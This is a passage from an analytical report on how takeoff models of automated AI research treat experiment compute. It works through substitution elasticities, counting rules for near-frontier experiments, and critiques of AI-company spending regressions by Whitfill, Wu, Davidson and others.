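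Whitfill solved the equations for complements. The slower-growing efficiency limits F. If that is A_exp, then F eventually grows in proportion to A_exp, and experiments can sustain their own acceleration only if φ_exp + λ is above 1. If they can't, F grows too slowly to make A_cog explode, unless φ_cog is itself above 1. The same reasoning applies the other way round when cognitive labour is slower. Leaving aside values of φ above 1, an explosion therefore needs both

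φ_exp + λ > 1 and φ_cog + λ > 1

An explosion requires only one of the two sums, λ + φ_cog or λ + φ_exp, to exceed 1 if cognitive labour and experiments are substitutes, but both if they are complements. Suppose λ and φ_cog are both 0.6 and φ_exp is 0.3. The sum is then 1.2 for cognitive labour and 0.9 for experiments, so the laboratory gets an explosion if the inputs are substitutes and a fizzle if they are complements. If φ_exp were 0.5, both sums would exceed 1 and the laboratory would get an explosion whatever the value of σ.

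Whitfill said he updated his view after solving the two equations. The paper had presented σ as crucial, with an explosion plausible above 1 and implausible below it. He then wrote that, in this framework, the distinction matters only when some kinds of efficiency have high enough returns to explode and others don't. If all of them do, an explosion follows either way.

The update depends on experiments having fixed capability, as Whitfill also noted, because the software gain cancels when experiments are near-frontier. The tracking exponent τ extends his result to intermediate cases. If A_exp also governs the efficiency of frontier runs, the number of experiments grows as A_exp^(1−τ), and the requirement for experiments becomes φ_exp + λ(1−τ) > 1. At τ = 1, this reduces to φ_exp > 1, the original obstacle. Splitting A in two therefore makes an explosion harder, since both kinds of efficiency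 must meet their requirements, but it doesn't resolve whether experiments must grow with frontier runs.

Two premises behind all these conditions can also fail. One is that AI fully automates research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies when AI labour can replace human labour in research, and explicitly leaves out the possibility that compute for experiments prevents an explosion. For an explosion to happen, a laboratory would have to automate the labour and also have enough compute for its experiments.

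The other premise is that the stock of chips is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors and lets higher economic output fund more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, and this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

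More chips relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments, however, only if the laboratory expands its experiment compute faster than its frontier runs.

### Two separate effects of the same assumption

The assumption about experiment size affects the σ that economists infer from past spending, and it also determines whether better software will relieve a future shortage of experiments.

Past prices and budgets can indicate whether two inputs are substitutes or complements. When one input becomes cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimising company shifts its budget towards the cheaper input if the two are substitutes, and towards the more expensive one if they are complements. In Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies, the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the share of the budget spent on wages also fell. Measured in raw compute, spending therefore shifted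 towards the input that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, the same budgets shifted towards the input that had become more expensive, which suggests complements.

In the projection, the assumption about experiments determines the column of the table of conditions, and σ determines the row. Raw compute and near-frontier experiments share the right-hand column because neither grows when software improves on fixed chips. The column changes only for someone who expects better software to increase the number of useful experiments. Counting raw compute yields a σ above 1, which corresponds to the bottom row, where φ + λ > 1 is enough for an explosion, while counting near-frontier experiments yields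 a σ below 1, which corresponds to the top row, where an explosion requires φ > 1. Two versions of one model, fitted to the same companies, can therefore lead to opposite predictions about an explosion solely because their estimates of σ differ.

The two effects don't have to go together. A forecaster could consistently accept that companies needed near-frontier experiments in the past, and therefore that labour and experiments are complements, but expect τ to be lower after automation because AI researchers will be better at extrapolating from small runs. This forecaster belongs in the top row, with the condition φ + λ(1−τ) > 1.

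Applying the σ estimated from raw compute to a projection in near-frontier experiments would be a mistake. That σ measures how easily labour replaces chips, and the same spending data imply a very different value for how easily labour replaces large experiments. Forethought's suggestion of keeping ρ the same while replacing compute with the number of experiments has a similar problem, since an estimate of ρ applies only to the inputs it was estimated for. In Forethought's case, the error doesn't affect the conclusion if τ really is 0, because the condition for an explosion then doesn't depend on σ.

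For values of τ in between, it may be impossible to estimate σ from the spending record. The price of a useful experiment would have risen more slowly than that of a near-frontier one, and at some value of τ it would have kept pace with wages. Relative prices would then hardly have moved, so companies would have had little reason to substitute between experiments and labor, and their spending would not show how easily they could.

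## What published takeoff models assume about experiment scale

Whitfill and Wu's model is the only one compared below that has a version assuming the near-frontier rule. Other modellers either leave experiments out of their equations or include the laboratory's physical compute and hold it constant. They usually do this for simplicity, but each choice implies an answer to whether experiments must grow.

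### Equations without experiments

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has a model in its supplementary materials in which labour is the only input:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here β is 1−φ, and L is proportional to A because AI does all the research. For simplicity, the model leaves out limits on compute and data. The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are averages over three fields of AI, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. With these values, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

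(These timings depend on λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill trust only the ratio, since a λ above 1 would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which they consider unrealistic. With the same ratio and λ = 0.6, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years.)

A labour-only model leaves out experiments, which has the same effect as assuming that the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers. It therefore gives the same result as the fixed-capability rule, which is the most favourable case for an explosion if the other parameters stay the same.

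The assumption greatly affects the forecast. Suppose instead that experiment compute is constant, σ is 1, and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share at OpenAI. Labour's exponent then falls from 1.40 to 0.47, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^−0.54. Each doubling takes 46% longer than the last, so the nine doublings take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

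The paper that presents the labour-only model discusses whether experiments must grow with frontier runs, but its simulation leaves this out. According to the paper, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. The paper says it is unclear whether they do. Small runs may reveal little about the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases and could get better at it.

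Eth and Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought also estimates r from the number of human researchers. They discuss fixed compute separately, as an obstacle that limits how many experiments a laboratory can run in parallel. They suggest that experiments and training runs could both keep getting faster, because better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. This is an informal version of the fixed-capability rule. They also give a lower estimate of r for fixed hardware, with a penalty to account for the help that growing compute gave past research. Their basic equation has no term for this penalty or for the efficiency gains.

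*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, excludes experiments by defining "compute" as inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. For an explosion to occur in its model, two things must improve fast enough: the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute, and the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations.

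His central estimate for the returns to efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. If experiment compute had half the weight in research and stayed constant, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between compute and labour, the returns would have to exceed 2. His 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so fewer than one simulation in ten would still produce an explosion. The 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if there are always enough experiments.

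The paper includes an elasticity of substitution, with a central value of 0.61, that describes how well one research task can make up for another. It finds that learning the exact value of this elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. This doesn't show that substitution between labour and experiments is unimportant, because the elasticity doesn't measure that kind of substitution.

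### A constant supply of experiment compute

Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 model for Forethought gives experiments their own term. In this report's notation, research effort is

F = L^(1−γ) · K_res^γ

Labour grows in proportion to A, while K_res stays constant. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ(1−γ)) times as long as the previous one. At the median values given earlier (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5), this factor is 0.97, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years of progress into less than one.

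In this equation, software efficiency doesn't multiply experiment compute, and the size of the frontier run doesn't appear. The model is still compatible with the near-frontier rule in one respect, because the number of near-frontier experiments is also constant if neither the chips nor the physical size of the frontier run changes. Its assumption about substitution is much less conservative, since setting σ to 1 removes the speed ceiling.

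In one variant, the laboratory retrains its models from scratch and uses some of its software progress to make training runs faster. Faster runs on the same chips use less compute. Under the near-frontier rule, experiments would also use less compute, so the laboratory could run more of them. Holding K_res constant leaves out this benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues present their models as diagrams in which arrows show how one quantity affects another. In the version with bottlenecks, experiment compute has an arrow to algorithmic improvements, and training compute has a separate arrow to AI capabilities. The diagram has no arrow from training compute to algorithmic improvements. The near-frontier rule would require one with a negative effect, because a larger frontier run makes each unit of experiment compute less useful.

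Cunningham and colleagues also avoid choosing a formula for how labour and experiments combine. They focus on how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, which a laboratory might be able to measure directly. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, from which Cunningham and colleagues calculate a recent figure of about 9%, though they think the reported gain is probably overstated.

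In this framework, a shortage of experiments would lower that percentage, because more capable AI adds less when experiments are scarce. The framework therefore doesn't require knowing in advance how experiments scale. But a measurement made while compute is growing quickly can't show how far the percentage would fall if the supply of chips were fixed.

### When the supply of chips grows

According to Forethought, Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes spending on compute, hardware research and partial automation as well as software. Epoch AI's GATE and the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also cover the wider economy. Once the number of chips can grow, raw compute and near-frontier experiments are no longer interchangeable, because frontier runs can use the new chips.

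In the economic version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, which draws on that 2026 work, more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more compute. The model assumes that experiment, inference and training compute each accumulate in proportion to output. If experiment and training compute grow in step, the number of near-frontier experiments stays flat. That would remove the feedback loop from output through experiments, which helps produce acceleration in the model, but the loops through training compute, data and the number of AI researchers would remain.

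The elasticities in these wider models don't show how easily labour can replace experiments, because they concern other inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth, including Davidson's and GATE, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on aggregate estimates for capital and labour. GATE uses 0.61, which Tadepalli also uses as his central value.

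### Experiments that shrink as AI improves

The takeoff forecast for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, relies less on estimated returns to research. According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and how much AI would speed up the work. They list smaller experiments among the ways that abundant AI labour could help, along with better-designed experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, they estimate a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder and a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman researcher.

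In this report's terms, the extrapolation factor x rises as AI improves, so researchers could run more experiments, even near-frontier ones, on the same number of chips. The large gap between the two speed-ups shows that progress depends heavily on research ability beyond coding, though smaller experiments account for only part of the gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked AI researchers how they would fare with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly. If the relationship is a power law, a 1% cut in compute slows progress by about 0.22%. The median values in Davidson and Houlden's model imply 0.3%, which would halve the pace after a tenfold cut, so compute matters somewhat less by the researchers' estimates than in the model.

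Under the near-frontier rule, losing nine-tenths of the experiment chips has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the frontier run with no extra experiment chips, because either change leaves a tenth as many experiments. At the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the frontier would grow tenfold in about a year and a half. The 40% slowdown is then a rough estimate of how much that growth would slow a laboratory whose experiment compute did not grow. If labour and experiments are complements, a second tenfold increase would slow it more than the first.

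In another survey, which Forethought cites, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Five researchers estimated how much full automation of AI research would speed up AI progress. Their direct estimates had a geometric mean of 5x, but the mean rose to 14x when they estimated the sources of speed-up separately, including fewer bugs and experiments at small scales. Since software accounts for about half of AI progress, these estimates correspond to speed-ups in software progress of 10x and 28x.

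### How the models compare

The table shows how each model's equations treat experiments. It notes separately where a paper discusses the issue only in words.

| Model | Experimental input | Does software efficiency multiply it? | Does the required size rise with the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | None in the basic equation; lower r as an allowance | Only in the discussion | No term |
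| Forethought, April 2025 | Physical compute, held constant | Only in the discussion | Only in the discussion |
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | Physical compute | No | No |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Near-frontier experiments | The gain cancels out | Yes, in full proportion |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Physical compute, held constant | No | No term |
| Ho and Whitfill | Physical compute, in one of two estimates | No | Only in the discussion |
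| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | None | No term | Only in the discussion |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Physical compute | No | No term; listed as unknown |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | None | No term | No term |

Ho and Whitfill complain that some earlier work neglects the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier runs. They call the effect potentially huge, citing the reversal in Whitfill and Wu's estimates. The complaint is fair about the equations, but it also applies to their own estimates, which use the amount of compute OpenAI buys and don't adjust for the growth of its training runs. The papers' discussions are more careful than their equations. Davidson raised this objection himself in his April 2025 note for Forethought, and several later papers list it as an open question.

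How much it matters that a model leaves out near-frontier experiments depends on the model. Counting them in Davidson and Houlden's model would not change the equation. It would affect the results only through σ and the returns to research, both of which modellers have to estimate from years when frontier runs were growing.

### How far the forecasts move

Ho and Whitfill directly test how including compute changes a model's forecast. They first estimate r from the number of research papers in each field, and get central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They then suppose that σ is 1, and that compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stops growing. Only the remaining third of research effort then grows with software, so they divide every estimate by three. This puts all the central values below 1, which changes the forecast from acceleration to a fizzle. However, the uncertainty is wide.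 Their 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and its upper end is still just above 1 after dividing by three.

Davidson and Houlden's model can be changed in the same way. Their returns parameter, r_cog, already includes the discount for fixed experiment compute, and they sample it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of draws are above 1, where progress accelerates after the initial jump. If experiments multiplied along with software and the other parameters stayed the same, the discount would disappear. With labour's weight at one half, the range would double to 0.8 to 7.2, and 90% of draws would be above 1. If experiments were instead near-frontier and complementary to labour, progress would eventually slow for every value in the range, because the model assumes that β is positive.

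These changes leave β at its old value, which may be a mistake. Whichever counting rule is correct also applied to the past progress from which modellers estimate r, so a modeller who changes the rule for the future should also re-estimate the returns.

Ho and Whitfill's second method makes this possible by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In their figures, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold, with compute making up 67% of effort. The next table repeats their calculation under each counting rule, using 4.5-fold annual growth in frontier training compute for the near-frontier row. The last column multiplies r by the share of research effort that would grow with software on fixed chips, assuming σ = 1, and progress accelerates if the result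 is above 1.

| Counting rule | Growth of research effort per year | Estimated r | Test for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.2x | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Fixed capability | 6.6x | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier | 1.2x | 7.6 | 2.5 |

Switching from raw compute to fixed-capability experiments does not turn a predicted fizzle into an explosion once r is re-estimated under the same rule. If better software will allow extra experiments in the future, it also allowed them in the past, so some of the progress credited to researchers and chips came from those experiments, and the estimate of r falls. When σ is 1, both rules always predict the same outcome for a laboratory. This also weakens Eth and Davidson's suggestion that experiments needing less compute could offset a fixed compute supply, since such experiments had already contributed to the progress behind their estimate of r.

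The more surprising result is that software progress would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips even if experiments had to be near frontier scale. Frontier runs grew faster than OpenAI's compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments it could run fell each year. Software efficiency still tripled, which implies that research was very productive for the effort that went into it. With chips fixed, the frontier run would stop growing, experiments would stop becoming scarcer, and the growing AI workforce would be enough to produce acceleration.

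This result shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The growth rate for training compute comes from a longer period than the OpenAI figures, and using fourfold or fivefold growth instead changes the result from 2.5 to 1.6 or 5.0. The calculation also assumes σ is 1. If labour and experiments are complements, as Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate implies, any acceleration would eventually end.

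## Estimates from the spending of AI companies

The estimate of σ that Forethought and Epoch AI argued over was based on data from US factories. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI company data, using how four companies had split their spending between staff and compute. They got two opposite results, which are only as reliable as the data and assumptions behind them.

### Inferring σ from budgets

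The method splits a company's planning into two steps. The company first decides how much research to do and how much compute to use for training and for serving customers. It then chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and experiment compute that delivers that much research. Only the second step is needed to estimate σ.

Let w be the cost of a researcher and r the price of a unit of compute. The company minimises

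w·H + r·K_res

while keeping research effort F(K_res, H) at the level it has chosen. (Human headcount, H, stands for all cognitive labour here, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025.) At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could shift a dollar from one to the other and get the same research for less. With the CES formula for F, this condition becomes

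ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of this line is σ, so a regression can estimate it.

In the near-frontier version, the company buys experiments instead of raw compute, and each experiment costs r · K_tra/x. Putting that price into the same condition and rearranging gives

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra + constant

The extrapolation factor x becomes part of the constant. Whitfill and Wu fit both equations by linear regression, with a separate constant for each company so that permanent differences between companies don't affect the slope.

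### Where the numbers come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (Those ranges add up to 25 firm-years, although the regressions report 27 observations.)

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount (H) | PitchBook, a business database | Doesn't separate researchers from other staff |
| Training compute (K_tra) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by company and year | Misses unlisted models; repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
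| Experiment compute (K_res) | One third of K_tra | Rests on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 |
| Wages (w) | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Guesswork for most companies and years |
| Compute price (r) | Cloud rental rates per unit of computation | Requires guesses about which chips each company used |

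Where Whitfill and Wu had no financial statements, they took a mid-level researcher's salary and assumed it was 40% of total pay. They call experiment compute their coarsest variable. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

### Opposite answers from the same budgets

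Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. Using near-frontier experiments, they estimate it at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

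The same budgets can support both conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that over several years wages stay flat, the price of compute halves, and a company triples its staff while its frontier run and its experiment compute each grow eightfold. Its wage bill triples and its bill for experiment compute quadruples, so its budget shifts towards compute.

After the price of compute halved, the company bought 2.7 times as much of it per researcher, which gives a σ of 1.4 for raw compute. But a frontier-sized experiment now takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The company runs the same number of experiments with three times the staff. It has shifted from experiments toward researchers, but not by enough to stop experiments from taking a larger share of the budget. This gives a σ of 0.8 for frontier-sized experiments.

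The pattern survived most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. In the table, the brackets give standard errors.

| Version | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
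| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

In the fifth row, Whitfill and Wu address the possibility that something else drives both wages and compute use. If researchers become more productive, for example, companies might pay them more and also give them more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore use only the price variation predicted by the local wages of skilled workers, because an AI company hardly influences those wages. The results barely change, though local wages predict prices less well in the near-frontier version.

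The evidence for substitutes is much weaker from 2020 onwards, when the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1. Whitfill and Wu posted an earlier version of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter noticed that their figures for research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018. He took this as a reason to doubt the near-frontier result as well, since that result also depends on companies having shifted their budgets towards compute.

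These standard errors are also probably too small, because the usual method of allowing for similarities within a company works poorly with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, based on their own judgment of how unreliable each variable was. This raised the standard errors to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. With a standard error of 0.42, a 95% range for the near-frontier σ extends up to about 0.7, the value from US manufacturing.

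### What the fixed ratio does to the near-frontier estimate

The study's more basic problem is its lack of independent data on experiments. Because K_res is always one third of K_tra, the number of near-frontier experiments, x · K_res/K_tra, is x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

Two lines of algebra show what the regression measures instead. The assumption gives

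ln(K_res/H) = ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H

Substituting this into the near-frontier equation and solving for headcount gives

ln H = constant − σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln K_tra

The estimate of σ no longer uses experiment compute. It depends on whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to compute prices, after allowing for the size of their training runs. The result of −0.10 means that a 10% higher relative wage went with about 1% more staff. This hiring pattern is evidence about experiments only if the assumption of a fixed ratio is correct.

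Errors in the training figures can also push this estimate below zero. If those figures were pure noise, the regression would in effect compare headcount with relative wages alone. Both rose over the decade, so the estimated σ would be negative whatever its true value. The actual figures are much better than noise, but they contain repeated years and missing models, so some of this bias is likely.

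In theory, the coefficients on relative wages and training compute in the headcount equation should also both equal σ in size, with opposite signs. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the wage coefficient alone and don't require the two to match. A regression with that requirement would compare growth in headcount with growth in the relative cost of a frontier run. Since headcount and relative cost have both risen, it would probably give a positive σ, like the 0.8 in the example. With equal weights on labour and experiments and λ = 1, unlimited labour could speed up research 16-fold if σ is 0.8, but hardly at all if σ is near zero.

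The fixed ratio also matters for the raw-compute estimate. Suppose experiment compute in the example grew only fivefold while the frontier run grew eightfold.

| | Experiment compute grows 8x | Experiment compute grows 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | 3x | 3x |
| Bill for experiment compute | 4x | 2.5x |
| σ with raw compute | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| σ with near-frontier experiments | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Both conclusions reverse because the budget has now shifted towards wages. Raw compute looks like a complement to labour, and near-frontier experiments look like a substitute for it. Whitfill and Wu's conclusions therefore depend on spending on experiment compute having grown faster than the wage bill, and they inferred that growth from training runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor in every year, only the constant would change, but a ratio that changed over the decade could change either result.

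### Missing compute and unusual markets

Another commenter on the forum version pointed out how much compute Epoch AI's list of models leaves out. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost roughly $30 million. OpenAI actually spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The commenter also wondered what the company's reported $3 billion of training compute had paid for, since it would have covered about 50 models the size of GPT-4. Some of it may really have been experiments. (The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments suggests the same.)

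Whitfill replied that an undercount by a constant factor would leave σ unchanged, though he accepted that the gap should make readers less certain. If true research compute is q times the measured amount, ln q moves into the constant and the slope stays the same, provided that q is unrelated to relative prices. That condition is hard to meet here because compute became cheaper relative to wages through most of the period. If the unlisted share of compute also trended up or down, q would be correlated with relative prices.

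Commenters also doubted that AI companies buy labour and compute in the way the method requires. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. A cost-minimising company with those returns would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought Anthropic's actual ratio was only about 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill replied that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would reduce the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold.

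The guesses about returns may be wrong, but companies may also have good reasons not to follow the textbook rule for spending. Some compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not have a market price. Companies may stockpile chips to earn revenue or to prepare for automated research. The main limit on hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new staff. AI researchers also receive much of their pay in shares, whose value has risen greatly since 2017. If total pay grew faster than salaries, the assumption that salary is always 40% of pay understates the growth in wages. Correcting it would lower the raw-compute σ, because the same increase in compute per researcher would then have followed a larger change in relative prices.

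Whitfill agreed that the cost-minimisation problem might be misspecified. Hiring quickly may cost more per person, large chip orders may come with discounts, and both effects may have changed over the years. He suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression as a partial remedy. He also agreed that σ might not be constant. If it falls as AI labour becomes abundant, an explosion could begin while labour and compute are substitutes and die out once σ drops below 1.

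Davidson's objection that the factory studies measure only the effect of adding workers also applies to estimates from company spending, and Whitfill accepted the point when a commenter raised it. A company can't hire people who think 30 times as fast, so past budgets provide almost no evidence about how far such researchers could make up for missing compute.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

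The raw-compute estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, which is wrong under the fixed-capability rule. In his exchange with Davidson, Whitfill concluded that the study had therefore understated how quickly compute was becoming cheaper. When he replaced the relative price w/r with w·A/r and assumed that A doubled every eight months, the estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The near-frontier estimate should not change, because A cancels out of the number of experiments.

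The same figures appear in the last row of the robustness table. Whitfill and Wu describe that check only as a different way of calculating compute prices, and say the results are qualitatively similar. But 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it, though only by about one standard error. On this evidence, the finding that labour and compute are substitutes would not hold if we assume that software makes experiments cheaper.

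However, the correction seems to be incomplete. If better software lets each chip run more experiments, it changes the quantity the company buys as well as the price. The input becomes A · K_res, so the equation should be

ln(A · K_res/H) = σ · ln(w·A/r) + constant

Whitfill's version has A only on the right-hand side. Adding it to the left raises the estimate by software's share of the movement in w·A/r. If all variables followed smooth trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 would together imply that w/r rose about 1.7-fold a year. Software improved about 2.8-fold a year, so its share is about two-thirds, and the correction raises σ from 0.89 to roughly 1.5.

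The direction of this result makes sense, because measuring compute in efficiency-adjusted units doesn't change how much a company spent on it. If the budget shifted towards compute as compute became cheaper, and better software made it cheaper still, the inputs look like substitutes on either measure. The exact value of σ matters little under the fixed-capability rule, because the condition for an explosion is the same for every σ.

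### Which estimate to believe

In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier estimate if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the coefficient on relative prices, but the coefficient changed drastically. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, but admitted in a footnote that this logic was far from airtight.

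The fixed ratio weakens the argument further. Whitfill and Wu calculated experiment compute from training compute, so training compute is part of the variable that the regression explains. Any error in the training figures therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and controlling for them can change the price coefficient even if raw compute is the right measure. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that the near-frontier regression fits better, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%.

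In the August 2025 paper they no longer chose between the two specifications. They weighed the argument about the control variable against the somewhat better data behind the raw-compute version, and said it was not obvious which was correct. They were still undecided in their 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues. Others still cite the study for the possibility that compute and labour are strong complements, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* did in October 2026. The study does support that as a possibility, but it doesn't give a value of σ that forecasters can use in a model with any confidence.

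### Measurements that could do better

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare how much progress they make. Random assignment would remove the worries about market prices and hidden causes that affect both wages and compute use. Every counting rule would also yield the same σ, because the teams would be working at the same time, with the same software and the same frontier run, so a team with twice the compute could run twice as many experiments under any rule.

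To find out whether the compute needed per experiment rises with the size of frontier training runs, a laboratory would have to repeat such a trial as its own runs grew and check whether teams needed more compute to make the same progress.

Giving many teams different budgets would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. This would also provide evidence about the kind of labour that matters in a takeoff, and a laboratory could increase the amount of AI labour a hundredfold, which it could hardly do with people.

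An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. In principle, the answers would determine λ, γ and σ, but doublings are too small to reveal much about σ. With equal weights and λ = 1, twice the researchers would raise progress 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.5, a difference few managers could detect. Ten times the researchers would raise it 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold respectively, so questions about large changes would be more useful, even though managers have less experience with them.

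AI companies could also publish how much compute they use for experiments each year. Those figures would replace the one-third assumption, and others could rerun the regressions with them because Whitfill has released the study's data file.

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest assigning compute budgets at random to see how much researchers can innovate without much compute. They also want controlled studies of how much software progress comes from better training data, because they would be less confident in an explosion driven by algorithms if progress depended mainly on data.

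Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal, which bears directly on the counting rule, is for researchers to develop algorithms in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones. If the gains carry over easily, companies don't need many large experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck than the near-frontier estimate implies. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full test would require a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

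## Whether fewer large experiments have slowed progress

In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson used the past decade to argue against the near-frontier objection. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen significantly over those ten years. He argued that if those experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the same period, and he assumed it had not.

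### Training runs against the supply of chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that a fixed share of this capacity goes to experiments and that a useful experiment takes a fixed fraction of the compute of a frontier run. The number of such experiments would then change by a factor of between 3.3/4 and 3.3/5 each year, a fall of 18% to 34%. Over ten years, it would fall between sevenfold and 64-fold, or 22-fold if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year.

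However, the two series cover different periods, so the ten-year figures are only illustrative. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a chip estimate that starts in 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold growth a year. At the top of that range, with training compute growing fourfold a year, the number of experiments would have risen slightly. The training estimate is an average over a long period and covers notable models, not only the largest, and there is little data on models released since 2024.

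Other data on chips imply steeper falls. Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. More recently, it found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

| Chip series | Growth per year | Yearly fall in near-frontier experiments if runs grow 4–5x |
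|---|---|---|
| Total AI capacity, since 2022 | 3.3x | 18–34% |
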